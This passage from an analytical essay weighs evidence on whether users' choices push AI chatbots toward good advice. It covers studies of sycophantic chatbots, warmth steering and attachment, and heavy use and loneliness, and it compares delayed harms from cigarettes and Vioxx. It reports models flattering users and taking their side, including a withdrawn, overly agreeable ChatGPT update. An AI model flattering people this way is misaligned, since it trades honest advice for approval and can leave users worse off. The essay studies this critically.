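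The more flattering chatbot raised people's certainty more but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A user who judged the two chatbots by how confident she felt afterwards would therefore tend to pick the one that had helped her less.

Overall, participants did not prefer the more flattering chatbot. Right after each decision, they rated how useful and enjoyable the conversation had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They knew the researchers would act on this choice for a few of them. On five-point scales, the more flattering version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this last difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

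Users reacted more strongly to a better model. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and users could not see which. They rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful and were about five percentage points more likely to want it again. Users here selected for something other than flattery, which probably included real helpfulness. They also wanted AI help most for tasks in which they later found it useful, and less for moral decisions than for others. These results are some of the best available evidence for the market argument.

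However, the tasks were very different from a quarrel with a brother. Being wrong about a tax bill doesn't mean a participant has treated her family badly. The chatbots wrote only about two sentences at a time, and participants had no history with the problem and no one to make up with afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann say flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is involved, and they mention the work on interpersonal conflict as a possible case.

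### Whether newer models flatter more

If users reward flattery, companies might supply more of it over time. For each of their 30 tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann sent two standard opening messages with opposite leanings to 54 other models from eight companies. They counted how many of the considerations in each reply supported the leaning in the message.

Every model gave more support than opposition on average. About 65% of them were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all of them were less sycophantic than the more flattering one. The first few models, released before 2024, were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has trended slightly upward, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more flattering chatbot.

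This is evidence against the idea that companies are racing to outdo each other in flattery. But the survey measures only one kind of sycophancy, in first replies about economic decisions. A model could balance its arguments about investments and still take the user's side in every family dispute. The researchers found no considerations they could classify in about a quarter of the replies and scored these replies as evenly balanced, which makes the models look more alike.

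The survey also counts each model once, however many users it has. If users moved from blunter models to more flattering ones, the average person would receive more flattery even if no model changed. A flat trend among models is therefore compatible with users selecting for flattery. One would also expect a flat trend if companies had already found the level of flattery that users like best.

### Whether the findings conflict

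The experiments seem to disagree about whether people prefer flattery, but they did not offer people the same choice.

| Study | What people compared with the flattering AI | Subject | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved of their actions | Interpersonal conflicts | The flattering AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a challenging one | Personal problems | The flattering AI (54.6% of people) |
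| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot, already somewhat flattering | Mostly economic decisions | The ordinary chatbot, slightly |

All three results would follow if people like a moderate amount of flattery best. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this possibility themselves, and suggest that existing models may already be close to that amount. An invented example shows what it would mean for the market. Put flattery on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that users like level 6 best but that advice is best at level 2:

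liking = 100 − (flattery − 6)²

advice quality = 100 − (flattery − 2)²

| AI | Flattery | Liking | Advice quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving | 0 | 64 | 96 |
| Neutral | 3 | 91 | 99 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 6 | 100 | 84 |
| More flattering | 9 | 91 | 51 |

Users would prefer the ordinary chatbot to the disapproving, neutral and more flattering ones. A researcher who compared it only with the disapproving chatbot would therefore conclude that people want flattery, but would conclude that they don't if the only comparison were with the more flattering one.

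Whether users' choices improve advice then depends on which products are for sale. Above level 6, reducing flattery makes an AI both better liked and better at advising, so selection works as the market's defenders say. Between levels 2 and 6, the covariance condition fails because more flattery makes the AI better liked but worse at advising. A company that raised flattery until users stopped liking the result would stop at 6, where advice quality is 84 instead of 100. Users' choices would have ruled out the worst products but not selected the best one. OpenAI may have gone past the level users like with its overly agreeable ChatGPT update of 2025, which it withdrew.

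No study has shown that the level of flattery users like most differs from the level that gives the best advice. If the two were the same, the market would look much better at selecting for quality in this case. Conlon and Schwardmann found that adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot made it less useful, but they did not test a version with less flattery, so their results can't show whether ordinary chatbots already flatter too much. Ibrahim's team compared flattering and neutral versions and found that people preferred the flattering one, even though it left them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. But their flattering chatbot had instructions to support the user and may have flattered more than an ordinary product does.

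The difference in subject could also explain the results, even if users don't prefer a middle level of flattery. People may want information when they work out a tax bill and support when they talk about a quarrel, so extra flattery would annoy them in the first conversation and please them in the second. If so, the average level of flattery in the market would matter less than whether an AI can tell these conversations apart, and users who bring it their personal problems would be most at risk. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying flattery in several steps and having the same people discuss both kinds of problem.

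For the market argument, comparing a flattering AI with a neutral one matters more than comparing it with a disapproving one, because no company is likely to sell a chatbot that condemns its customers. The realistic alternative to a flattering product is one that sometimes says, politely, that the brother has a point. In the three-way choice, about 45% of people chose either the neutral or the challenging version, which is enough to support a product. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People who want candour may therefore be able to find a candid AI and keep using it, while a larger group chooses one that agrees with them.

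## What continued use shows about benefit

The third premise of the market argument is that users stay with the AI products that advise them well and leave the others. Someone who picks a chatbot after ten minutes may be responding to its manner, but someone who has come back every week for a year has had time to find out how useful it is to her. Her return is better evidence of benefit than her first impression, though how much better depends on why she returns.

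### Reasons for coming back

Suppose a man starts talking to a chatbot every evening after his divorce and is still doing so a year later. The company's records show a loyal user, but at least five different explanations would fit those records, and each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

| Why he returns | What would point to this reason |
|---|---|
| The chatbot helps him | People who get access by lottery do better than people who don't, and those who gain most use it most |
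| Habit | He opens it at the same hour whether or not anything is on his mind, and uses it less after a few weeks' break without feeling worse |
| Attachment | He is upset when the company changes the chatbot's personality, and an equally capable replacement doesn't satisfy him |
| His alternatives have withered | He sees his friends less than he did when he started, and needs the chatbot less once they are back in touch |
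| Leaving is costly | He moves to a rival as soon as he can take his stored history with him |

Several of these can be true at once. The chatbot may have helped him through the first months and then become a habit, like much of the social media use that Allcott and colleagues studied.

Continued use is evidence of benefit only if the people a product helps are more likely to keep using it than the people it doesn't help. Suppose a chatbot helps half of the people who try it. If 80% of the people it helps and 40% of the others are still using it after three months, then two thirds of the remaining users are people it helps. If habit and attachment keep 70% of the others using it, that share drops to 53%, barely above the original 50%. Help can also end the need for the product, as a fast cure does in Tanaka and colleagues' model of remedies. If only 50% of the people it helps keep using it,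 compared with 70% of the others, the share falls to 42%, and continued use is weak evidence that the product does not help the person using it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still find it harder to go without one. Benefit is different from both, since physiotherapy can help people who neither like nor want it. Retention is closer to wanting than to liking or benefit.

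Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people spend a month with a warm, sociable AI. They controlled its warmth with a method called steering. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers. The researchers trained another list, the steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, each pairing a friendly, personal reply with a formal, detached one. Adding the vector to the model's numbers at one layer made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made detached ones more likely.

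The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by multiplying the vector by numbers from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unaltered. Written instructions can also make a model friendlier, but steering allows finer adjustments, and a user can't undo it by asking the AI to act more like a friend or a tool.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

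Participants rated the AI after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a warm version (a dose above zero) rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold version (below zero) rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from rising ratings of the cold AI, and the rest from falling ratings of the warm one. If both trends had continued in straight lines, which isn't guaranteed, the cold AI would have caught up in the seventh week.

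Participants, however, rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful on average, and this did not change over the month. They could evidently judge how useful the AI was separately from how pleasant it was. A company selecting for engagement would therefore have chosen the warm AI without getting a more helpful one.

Attachment to the warm AI grew even as its appeal declined. Each Friday, participants reported how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Separation distress was 6 points higher among users of the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Users of the warm versions also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although their sense that the AI understood them had been falling.

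None of this measurably improved their psychosocial health. Emotional health, a score based mainly on well-being, anxiety and depression, did not differ between users of warm and cold versions. Social health, based on loneliness and contact with other people, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. People felt a little better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect also shrank with repetition.

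Over the month, people who talked about personal problems rated the AI about 4 points less helpful than people who debated policy did, but relied on it more. The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. The personal-problems group also finished with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Part of the gap in reliance is unsurprising, because one question asked whether participants wished they could discuss their problems with the AI between sessions. But if people were returning for the help, it is harder to explain why reliance kept growing as helpfulness fell.

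The worse emotional health may not mean that these conversations did harm. People who had discussed personal problems for a month had about the same emotional health as those who had used the AI only once, while those who had debated policy had slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the time would have been better spent on something else. They did not assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within the main trial.

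### How far the separation goes

Kirk and colleagues also estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. These results give the market argument reasonable support, since the largest group both wanted and liked the AI more over time, but continued use by the 23% would mislead an observer.

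Slightly more people were in this last group with a warm AI than with a cold one, about one extra person in 23, or roughly four percentage points. Most of the people in the group would therefore probably have been in it with a cold AI too. The difference was about one in 11 when comparing people who talked about personal problems with a warm AI to people who debated policy with a cold one.

Sadness at the end of a week's conversations is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Average sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and people may be sorry to finish a study they enjoyed. To get beyond self-reports, the researchers told participants at the end that they were shutting down the servers and offered them the chance to say goodbye. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. The odds were twice as high as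 after a single session, which is consistent with attachment growing with use. But overall, warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

The trial can't show how many people would have kept using each version by choice, because the researchers paid participants by the hour and added bonuses for completed weeks. With these payments, dropout did not differ between versions.

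Steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, its sycophancy rate rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than participants experienced. Some of the warm AI's early appeal may therefore have come from its tendency to agree with participants.

### A middle dose

Engagement, attachment, the tendency to see the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues think that an AI's heavy displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things put people off. The curve has the same shape as in the invented example about flattery, so users' preferences would favour a moderately warm AI over a plain one that was just as helpful.

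To see where products stand on this curve, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it sought a relationship. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as Llama at a dose of 0.28. They emphasise that this is close to the dose with the strongest effects, though it is only just over halfway from the unaltered model to that dose.

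The trend is what one would expect if companies were selecting for what people like in short trials, but it doesn't prove that they are. Companies may also copy one another, and the replies a language model labels friendly may not be the ones users find friendly. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, by contrast, found no clear rise in flattery after 2024. Models may have become friendlier without taking the user's side more often in decisions about money.

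### Heavy use and loneliness

If continued use reflected benefit, one might expect the heaviest users to be doing best. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined this for ChatGPT using records of ordinary use and an experiment.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode most closely. Even in this group, most people showed most of the cues rarely or never. The cues were common in the most emotional tenth, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations. For these people, attachment is a likely reason to return.

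Emotional use did not generally increase over time. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, the share of conversations containing a given emotional cue mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. The records don't show why. These users may have talked more emotionally to ChatGPT because of how it replied, or because of something in their lives, such as a parent's illness.

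The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Heavy voice users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. We would expect such distress from people who are attached to ChatGPT, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend, and people chose whether to respond.

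In the experiment, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the experiment. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, practical or no set topic). On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start but also spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

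Phang and colleagues initially reported several differences between the groups. For example, after adjusting for how long people had used ChatGPT, they found that those with a voice version were less lonely than those with text. The revised account, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the version or the topic on any of the four outcomes (loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use). The revision deserves more weight because adjusting for time spent is risky when the version may itself affect how long people talk, and the heaviest tenth of users most often had the engaging voice and no set topic.

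The remaining result is a correlation. People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, had less contact with others, and showed more signs of dependence. In the tenths of users with the heaviest use, contact with others fell during the month and dependence rose.

The researchers randomised the version and the topic, not the amount of use, so this result doesn't establish harm. Lonely people may just use a chatbot more. Suppose that on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, lonely participants start at 3.0 and the rest at 1.5. The lonely participants talk to ChatGPT for an hour a day and improve to 2.6, while the others talk to it for five minutes a day and improve to 1.4. Heavy users would end the month much lonelier than light users, even though ChatGPT helped them four times as much.

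Measuring how each person changed accounts for differences in starting points, but not for events during the study. If a participant's relationship ends in the second week, she will probably see fewer people, feel lonelier and have more free evenings to talk to ChatGPT. Her use and her loneliness would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Alternatively, she may have become lonelier because evenings with ChatGPT replaced evenings with friends. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by giving some randomly chosen participants a daily limit.

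The market argument depends heavily on whether chatbot use relieves loneliness or adds to it, and the same usage records fit both explanations. Heavy use shows where the product does most good if lonely people use it more because it relieves their loneliness. But if the chatbot keeps them at home, the company's most active users are the ones it harms most.

### Repetition and memory

People may also come to value an adviser more just because they have used it more. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. For a second group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire.

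In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it more competent and more useful, and became more willing to take its advice. These increases were about as large for the chatbot with no memory, which had no more information about its user on the fifth day than on the first. Participants' ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change. It is more likely that familiarity raised people's trust than that some later topics suited the chatbot better. If so, long-term users think well of an assistant partly because they have used it for a long time.

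This seems to conflict with the falling appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured. But their trial was longer, and five days may be too short for people to tire of a chatbot. In the longer trial, people found the warm versions less engaging over time and felt less understood, but their overall ratings of the warm AI's helpfulness relative to the cold one stayed level.

Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and at first it made them less willing to take its advice. In the group with conversation summaries, this happened on the first day, before there was anything to summarise, so the instructions to personalise may have changed how the chatbot talked. Kirk and colleagues also gave half of their participants an AI with memory. People clearly noticed the memory, but it did not affect how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI.

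These results count against the idea that memory makes people emotionally attached to an assistant, but they don't show whether people stay to avoid losing their stored history. Nobody in either study could switch to another assistant, and a few weeks of short conversations are easy to replace. Someone whose assistant has three years of her medical questions and family history would lose more by switching, even if she had stopped liking it. Researchers could test this by letting a random group of users transfer their history to a rival and checking how many more of them leave than in a group without that option.

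There is also some evidence that using a chatbot can make people less comfortable asking others for advice. After five days, participants whose chatbot had no memory or had conversation summaries were less comfortable than before about asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that draws on a stored file seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. Together with the slightly lower social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, this makes it plausible that some people keep using chatbots because turning to other people has become less appealing. But all participants in the five-day study used AI, and answering questions about advice every day may have changed how they felt about asking for it.

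### An app whose users did benefit

The best case for treating use as a sign of benefit comes from an app designed for well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks students how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as taking a walk or complimenting a friend. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app or wait for it, and asked those who got it to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

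Students with the app did better on several measures. On a scale from 0 to 36, their positive feelings rose from 18.9 to 19.4, while those of the waiting group fell from 18.5 to 17.2. Loneliness, on a scale from 3 to 9, fell from 5.6 to 5.1 with the app and from 5.6 to 5.4 without it. App users' sense of belonging and resilience increased more than the waiting group's, and their mindfulness fell much less. They also did better on a general measure of flourishing. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in their studies.

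Six of about a dozen main outcomes showed statistically significant differences, all in the app's favour, though the gains were small and most were only narrowly significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Because the outcomes overlap, this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. A larger worry is that students knew they had received a well-being app and may have expected to feel better. The waiting group was not given another app for comparison, a weakness that Cachia and colleagues acknowledge.

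Two of the six authors are employees and board members of Flourish Science, the company behind the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three declared no conflict of interest and led recruitment and data collection. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data.

Taken at face value, the trial shows that people can use an AI product repeatedly and be better off for it. Ibrahim and colleagues made the same model, GPT-4o, flattering or challenging by changing its instructions, so it can serve people well or badly depending on what a company builds around it. Flourish directs its users back to other people, which may be why loneliness fell.

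The trial provides much less evidence about whether benefit keeps people coming back. Students reported their own use, and the paper gives an average of 3.5 days a week, but its figures for each fortnight work out at about 2.6. It doesn't report whether students who used the app more gained more. The share who opened it at all fell from 96% in the first fortnight to 76% in the last, even though the app seems to have helped on average and the researchers had asked everyone to keep using it. Those who returned had reasons besides benefit, because the app awards badges, counts days of use and can send daily reminders.

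A stronger test would give some students Flourish and others a chatbot built only to be good company, without telling either group how often to use it. If, months later, the Flourish group were still using it and doing better than the other group, who had stopped using theirs, retention would have identified the product that helped.

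## How long a delayed harm takes to reach the market

The Kenyan trial of business advice tracked profits for two months, and the Flourish trial lasted six weeks. A product that only began to harm people after two years would pass both. Defenders of the market can reply that customers use a product for longer than a trial lasts and will leave once the damage shows. How many people are harmed before then depends on how long the damage takes to show and how fast the product gains users.

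### The lag and its arithmetic

A delayed harm is damage that appears so long after use that the user doesn't readily connect it with the product. The lag is the time from first use until the damage shows. While everyone waits, the number of users grows by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the number of users doubles every year and the harm takes five years to show, 32 times (2⁵) as many people are exposed by then as at the start.

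Suppose a million people begin planning their retirement with a chatbot whose advice eventually ruins one user in 100. After five years, 10,000 of them have been ruined. By then another 31 million people have started using the chatbot, and 310,000 of them are on course to be ruined too. A warning would save most of those 310,000 if they only have to stop following the advice, but not if they have already locked up their savings.

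Growth also affects what new users hear about the chatbot. Even if nobody has left, only one user in 32 has used it long enough for the damage to show. The rest can recommend it in good faith, so a fast-growing product tends to have a good reputation whether or not it causes delayed harm.

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and about 1.2 billion in September 2026, although PYMNTS cites a lower estimate of 1.1 billion monthly users. Twelvefold growth in just under three years means doubling every nine or ten months. If advice given in late 2023 did harm that takes three years to appear, at most one in twelve of today's users could have experienced that harm by now. Growth can't continue at this rate, since six more doublings would give ChatGPT 77 billion users. Once it levels off, the typical user will have used ChatGPT for longer, and delayed harms will be easier to see.

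### How many people it takes to see a modest harm

Time alone doesn't make a harm visible. Suppose that 5% of people run into serious debt within five years, and that a chatbot's advice raises this to 6%. For 1.2 billion users, the difference would be 12 million people. To find it, a researcher would compare a group of users with a group of non-users, and the standard formula for the size of each group is

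people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists. With risks of 5% and 6%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

So the researcher needs about 16,300 people in all, and even that assumes the two groups are alike in everything except the chatbot.

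An individual can compare only the people she knows. If she knows 150, and half of them use the chatbot, she should expect 4.5 cases of serious debt among the users and 3.75 among the rest. In about a third of such circles, chance would leave the users with fewer cases than the non-users. Larger effects are much easier to detect. If the advice doubled the risk from 5% to 10%, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect it, though that is still more than one person can keep track of.

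### Cigarettes

Smoking has a very large effect on health, so the main obstacle to recognizing the harm was time. According to *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, physicians believed for centuries that tobacco had medicinal value, and people chewed it during the London plague of 1665 to protect against infection. *Maintaining momentum* describes how mass smoking came later, after the cigarette-rolling machine of the 1880s and heavy advertising. By US government figures, annual consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963.

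*This is not a pipe* puts the delay between the spread of smoking and the epidemic of lung cancer at about 25 years. American data fit that estimate, since the death rate from lung cancer among men peaked around 1990, 27 years after cigarette consumption did.

Doctors saw lung cancer rising long before they agreed on the cause. Isaac Adler suggested a link with smoking in 1912. *Medicine and the Public* reports that the incidence of lung cancer in men over 45 in Britain rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945, and that people at first thought better diagnosis might explain it. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* lists another suspected cause, car exhaust, to which men were more exposed than women. Two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, compared the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer, but researchers writing in English mostly overlooked them until much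 later.

The studies that changed opinion on smoking came in 1950. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. Nearly every man in both groups smoked, which helps explain why smokers hadn't noticed the link themselves. A man whose friends all smoke has nobody to compare them with, and most of them won't get lung cancer.

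According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered the link between smoking and lung cancer proven by 1954, and studies that followed healthy people over time found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day made death from lung cancer 40 times as likely. If that means a rise from 0.5% to 20%, the formula gives a sample of only about 34 people per group. A study that followed 34 heavy smokers and 34 non-smokers until they died would probably have shown the difference, but it would have taken decades. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* recounts that Doll and Hill followed 40,701 British doctors for fifty years.

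The news began to reach the public by 1953. Tobacco companies fought it, but many smokers switched to filter cigarettes, which went from almost none of the American market to about half of it within the decade. These smokers were trying to choose a safer product, but they chose by a feature they could see, and the filters didn't make smoking safe. Consumption per adult kept rising for nine years after scientists considered the matter settled. Its lasting decline began after official reports by the Royal College of Physicians in Britain in 1962 and the US Surgeon General in 1964. The legal settlement came last, in 1998, when the largest American manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

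So scientists recognized the harm first, then regulators and customers, and then the courts. The history of a painkiller suggests that nicotine's addictiveness explains only part of the delay.

### Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the drug rofecoxib, in May 1999. Vioxx relieved arthritis pain and was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial that Bombardier and colleagues published in November 2000, 8,076 patients took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. The trial was designed to compare serious stomach problems, and patients on Vioxx had about half as many. But 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

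Merck explained the finding by saying that naproxen protects the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out, because nobody in it took a placebo. In April 2002 the FDA had the finding added to Vioxx's label, but the drug stayed on sale and earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003.

A second trial, designed to test whether Vioxx prevents growths in the bowel, settled the question. Bresalier and colleagues gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo. Of those on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval and almost four after the first trial appeared. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

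Vioxx wasn't addictive and its users had plenty of alternatives, but they couldn't have noticed the harm. In a placebo-controlled trial, there were 1.50 cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, per 100 people per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen about one extra case every three years, among people old enough to have heart attacks anyway. But every patient could judge the pain relief, which came at once.

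The harm may not have been slow. According to the published trial, the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, but the journal later corrected this claim because the analysis didn't support it. So even a harm that strikes early can take years to reach the market if each case looks like ordinary bad luck.

It took about five years of sales to prove that Vioxx was harmful, compared with more than half a century of mass production for cigarettes. The main difference is that researchers had tested Vioxx in randomized trials.

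### Social media before the courts

By contrast, courts have acted on claims that social media harms children while scientists still disagree about them. Instagram, which Meta owns, opened in 2010. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported both verdicts. The Los Angeles jury awarded the woman $6 million. According to El Comercio's *Acuerdo histórico que pone freno al diseño digital adictivo*, Meta's share is 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, owes the rest.

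A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies were appealing by mid-July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

The New Mexico jury had set a penalty of $375 million. In August, Meta agreed to pay far more, up to $18 billion, to nearly every US state and territory and to change Instagram and Facebook, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Florida rejected the deal as too small, and Meta will hold back $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. About 9,800 personal injury cases are pending against the four largest platforms. At the end of October, Meta settled with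 the second of two teenagers whose case was about to go to trial in Los Angeles, which left Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only remaining defendant. One of the two, now 18, had started using YouTube at three and the other platforms at about nine.

A verdict is weaker evidence of harm than a clinical trial like the one that led to Vioxx's withdrawal. A jury decides whether a company was negligent toward one person, and it can be wrong about the cause. In the 1990s, American juries awarded millions of dollars to women who blamed silicone breast implants for immune diseases, but in 1999 the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence of a link. Cunningham and colleagues' figures show that ranking changes have small average effects on well-being, which also leaves doubt about how common the harm is. But if the juries are right, the harm had about sixteen years to reduce demand for Instagram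 and YouTube, and both still had plenty of users.

### Versions that leave before their effects appear

The fifth premise of the market argument is that selection happens before the product changes. Cigarettes and Vioxx stayed the same long enough for someone to study them. Customs can last for generations, so a way of preparing manioc could develop that removes its slow-acting poison. The models behind ChatGPT have been in use for much shorter periods. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For GPT-5.5, the launch date comes from MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) and the retirement date from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

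| Model | Entered ChatGPT | Left ChatGPT | Time on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months, with a short break |
| GPT-4.1 | May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | October 2026 | Under 6 months |

If people start using a version at a steady rate while it is on offer, the share of its users in whom a harm has shown by the time it leaves is

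1 − (lag ÷ time on offer)

or zero if the lag is longer than the time on offer. For a recipe that people keep for a century and a poisoning that takes twenty years, the share is 80%. For a model on offer for six months, a harm that takes three months will have shown in half of the users, and one that takes six months or more in none.

OpenAI also changes models after release. It altered the everyday version of GPT-5.5 about a month after launch to make it more natural in conversation and better paced in practical help. In February 2026 it changed how GPT-5.2 answered people asking for advice. In January 2026 it accidentally cut GPT-5.2's thinking time at one setting, then restored it in early February.

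Users may hardly notice the replacement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that when a model is retired, old conversations continue with its successor. A woman who had discussed her divorce with GPT-5.1 all winter would have found the same conversation in mid-March, with a different model writing the answers. Some paying customers can keep a particular version for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that anyone who has expressly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol keeps it, while those who have chosen "Latest" move to each new release. Free users get whichever model OpenAI assigns them.

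The best reply is that selection can work even after a version is gone, because companies and their design habits last longer. These habits include how readily a company's models agree with people and how often an answer ends by offering more. If a habit does harm, users can learn to avoid companies that have it, just as someone may distrust a car maker because of a model it no longer sells.

A delayed harm can still reach the market, because a product's features and its maker can outlast any one version. The Los Angeles plaintiffs blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, which have remained through many versions of the apps. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed gave users more support than opposition, so that tendency has also persisted across model generations. Merck was still in business in 2007 to settle claims over a drug it had stopped selling in 2004.

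But users can't avoid a harm by switching products if every company's product causes it. When quality doesn't vary between products, its covariance with growth is zero. A smoker who changed brands in 1940 was no better off, because every brand caused cancer. He could protect himself only by giving up cigarettes. Chatbot users would be in the same position if the harm came from something all the leading models do.

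When companies do differ, users still have to connect the harm to the chatbot's behavior. Suppose a man buys into a franchise in 2026 because a chatbot was enthusiastic about it, and the business fails in 2029. If he blames the chatbot, the company can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it fixed the problem two years ago. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an update to make GPT-6's answers less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, while the main model on the more expensive plans stayed unchanged. If such changes work, a customer who leaves because of old advice may be leaving a product that has since improved, so his departure is weak evidence about the quality of its current advice.

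The reply is more convincing as a claim that companies fear the consequences of delayed harm. A company that expects to exist in ten years has a reason to avoid repeating Merck's experience. But this deterrent depends on managers' foresight and on someone being able to prove the harm later, and it does not involve users testing the advice.

### What companies could see that a village could not

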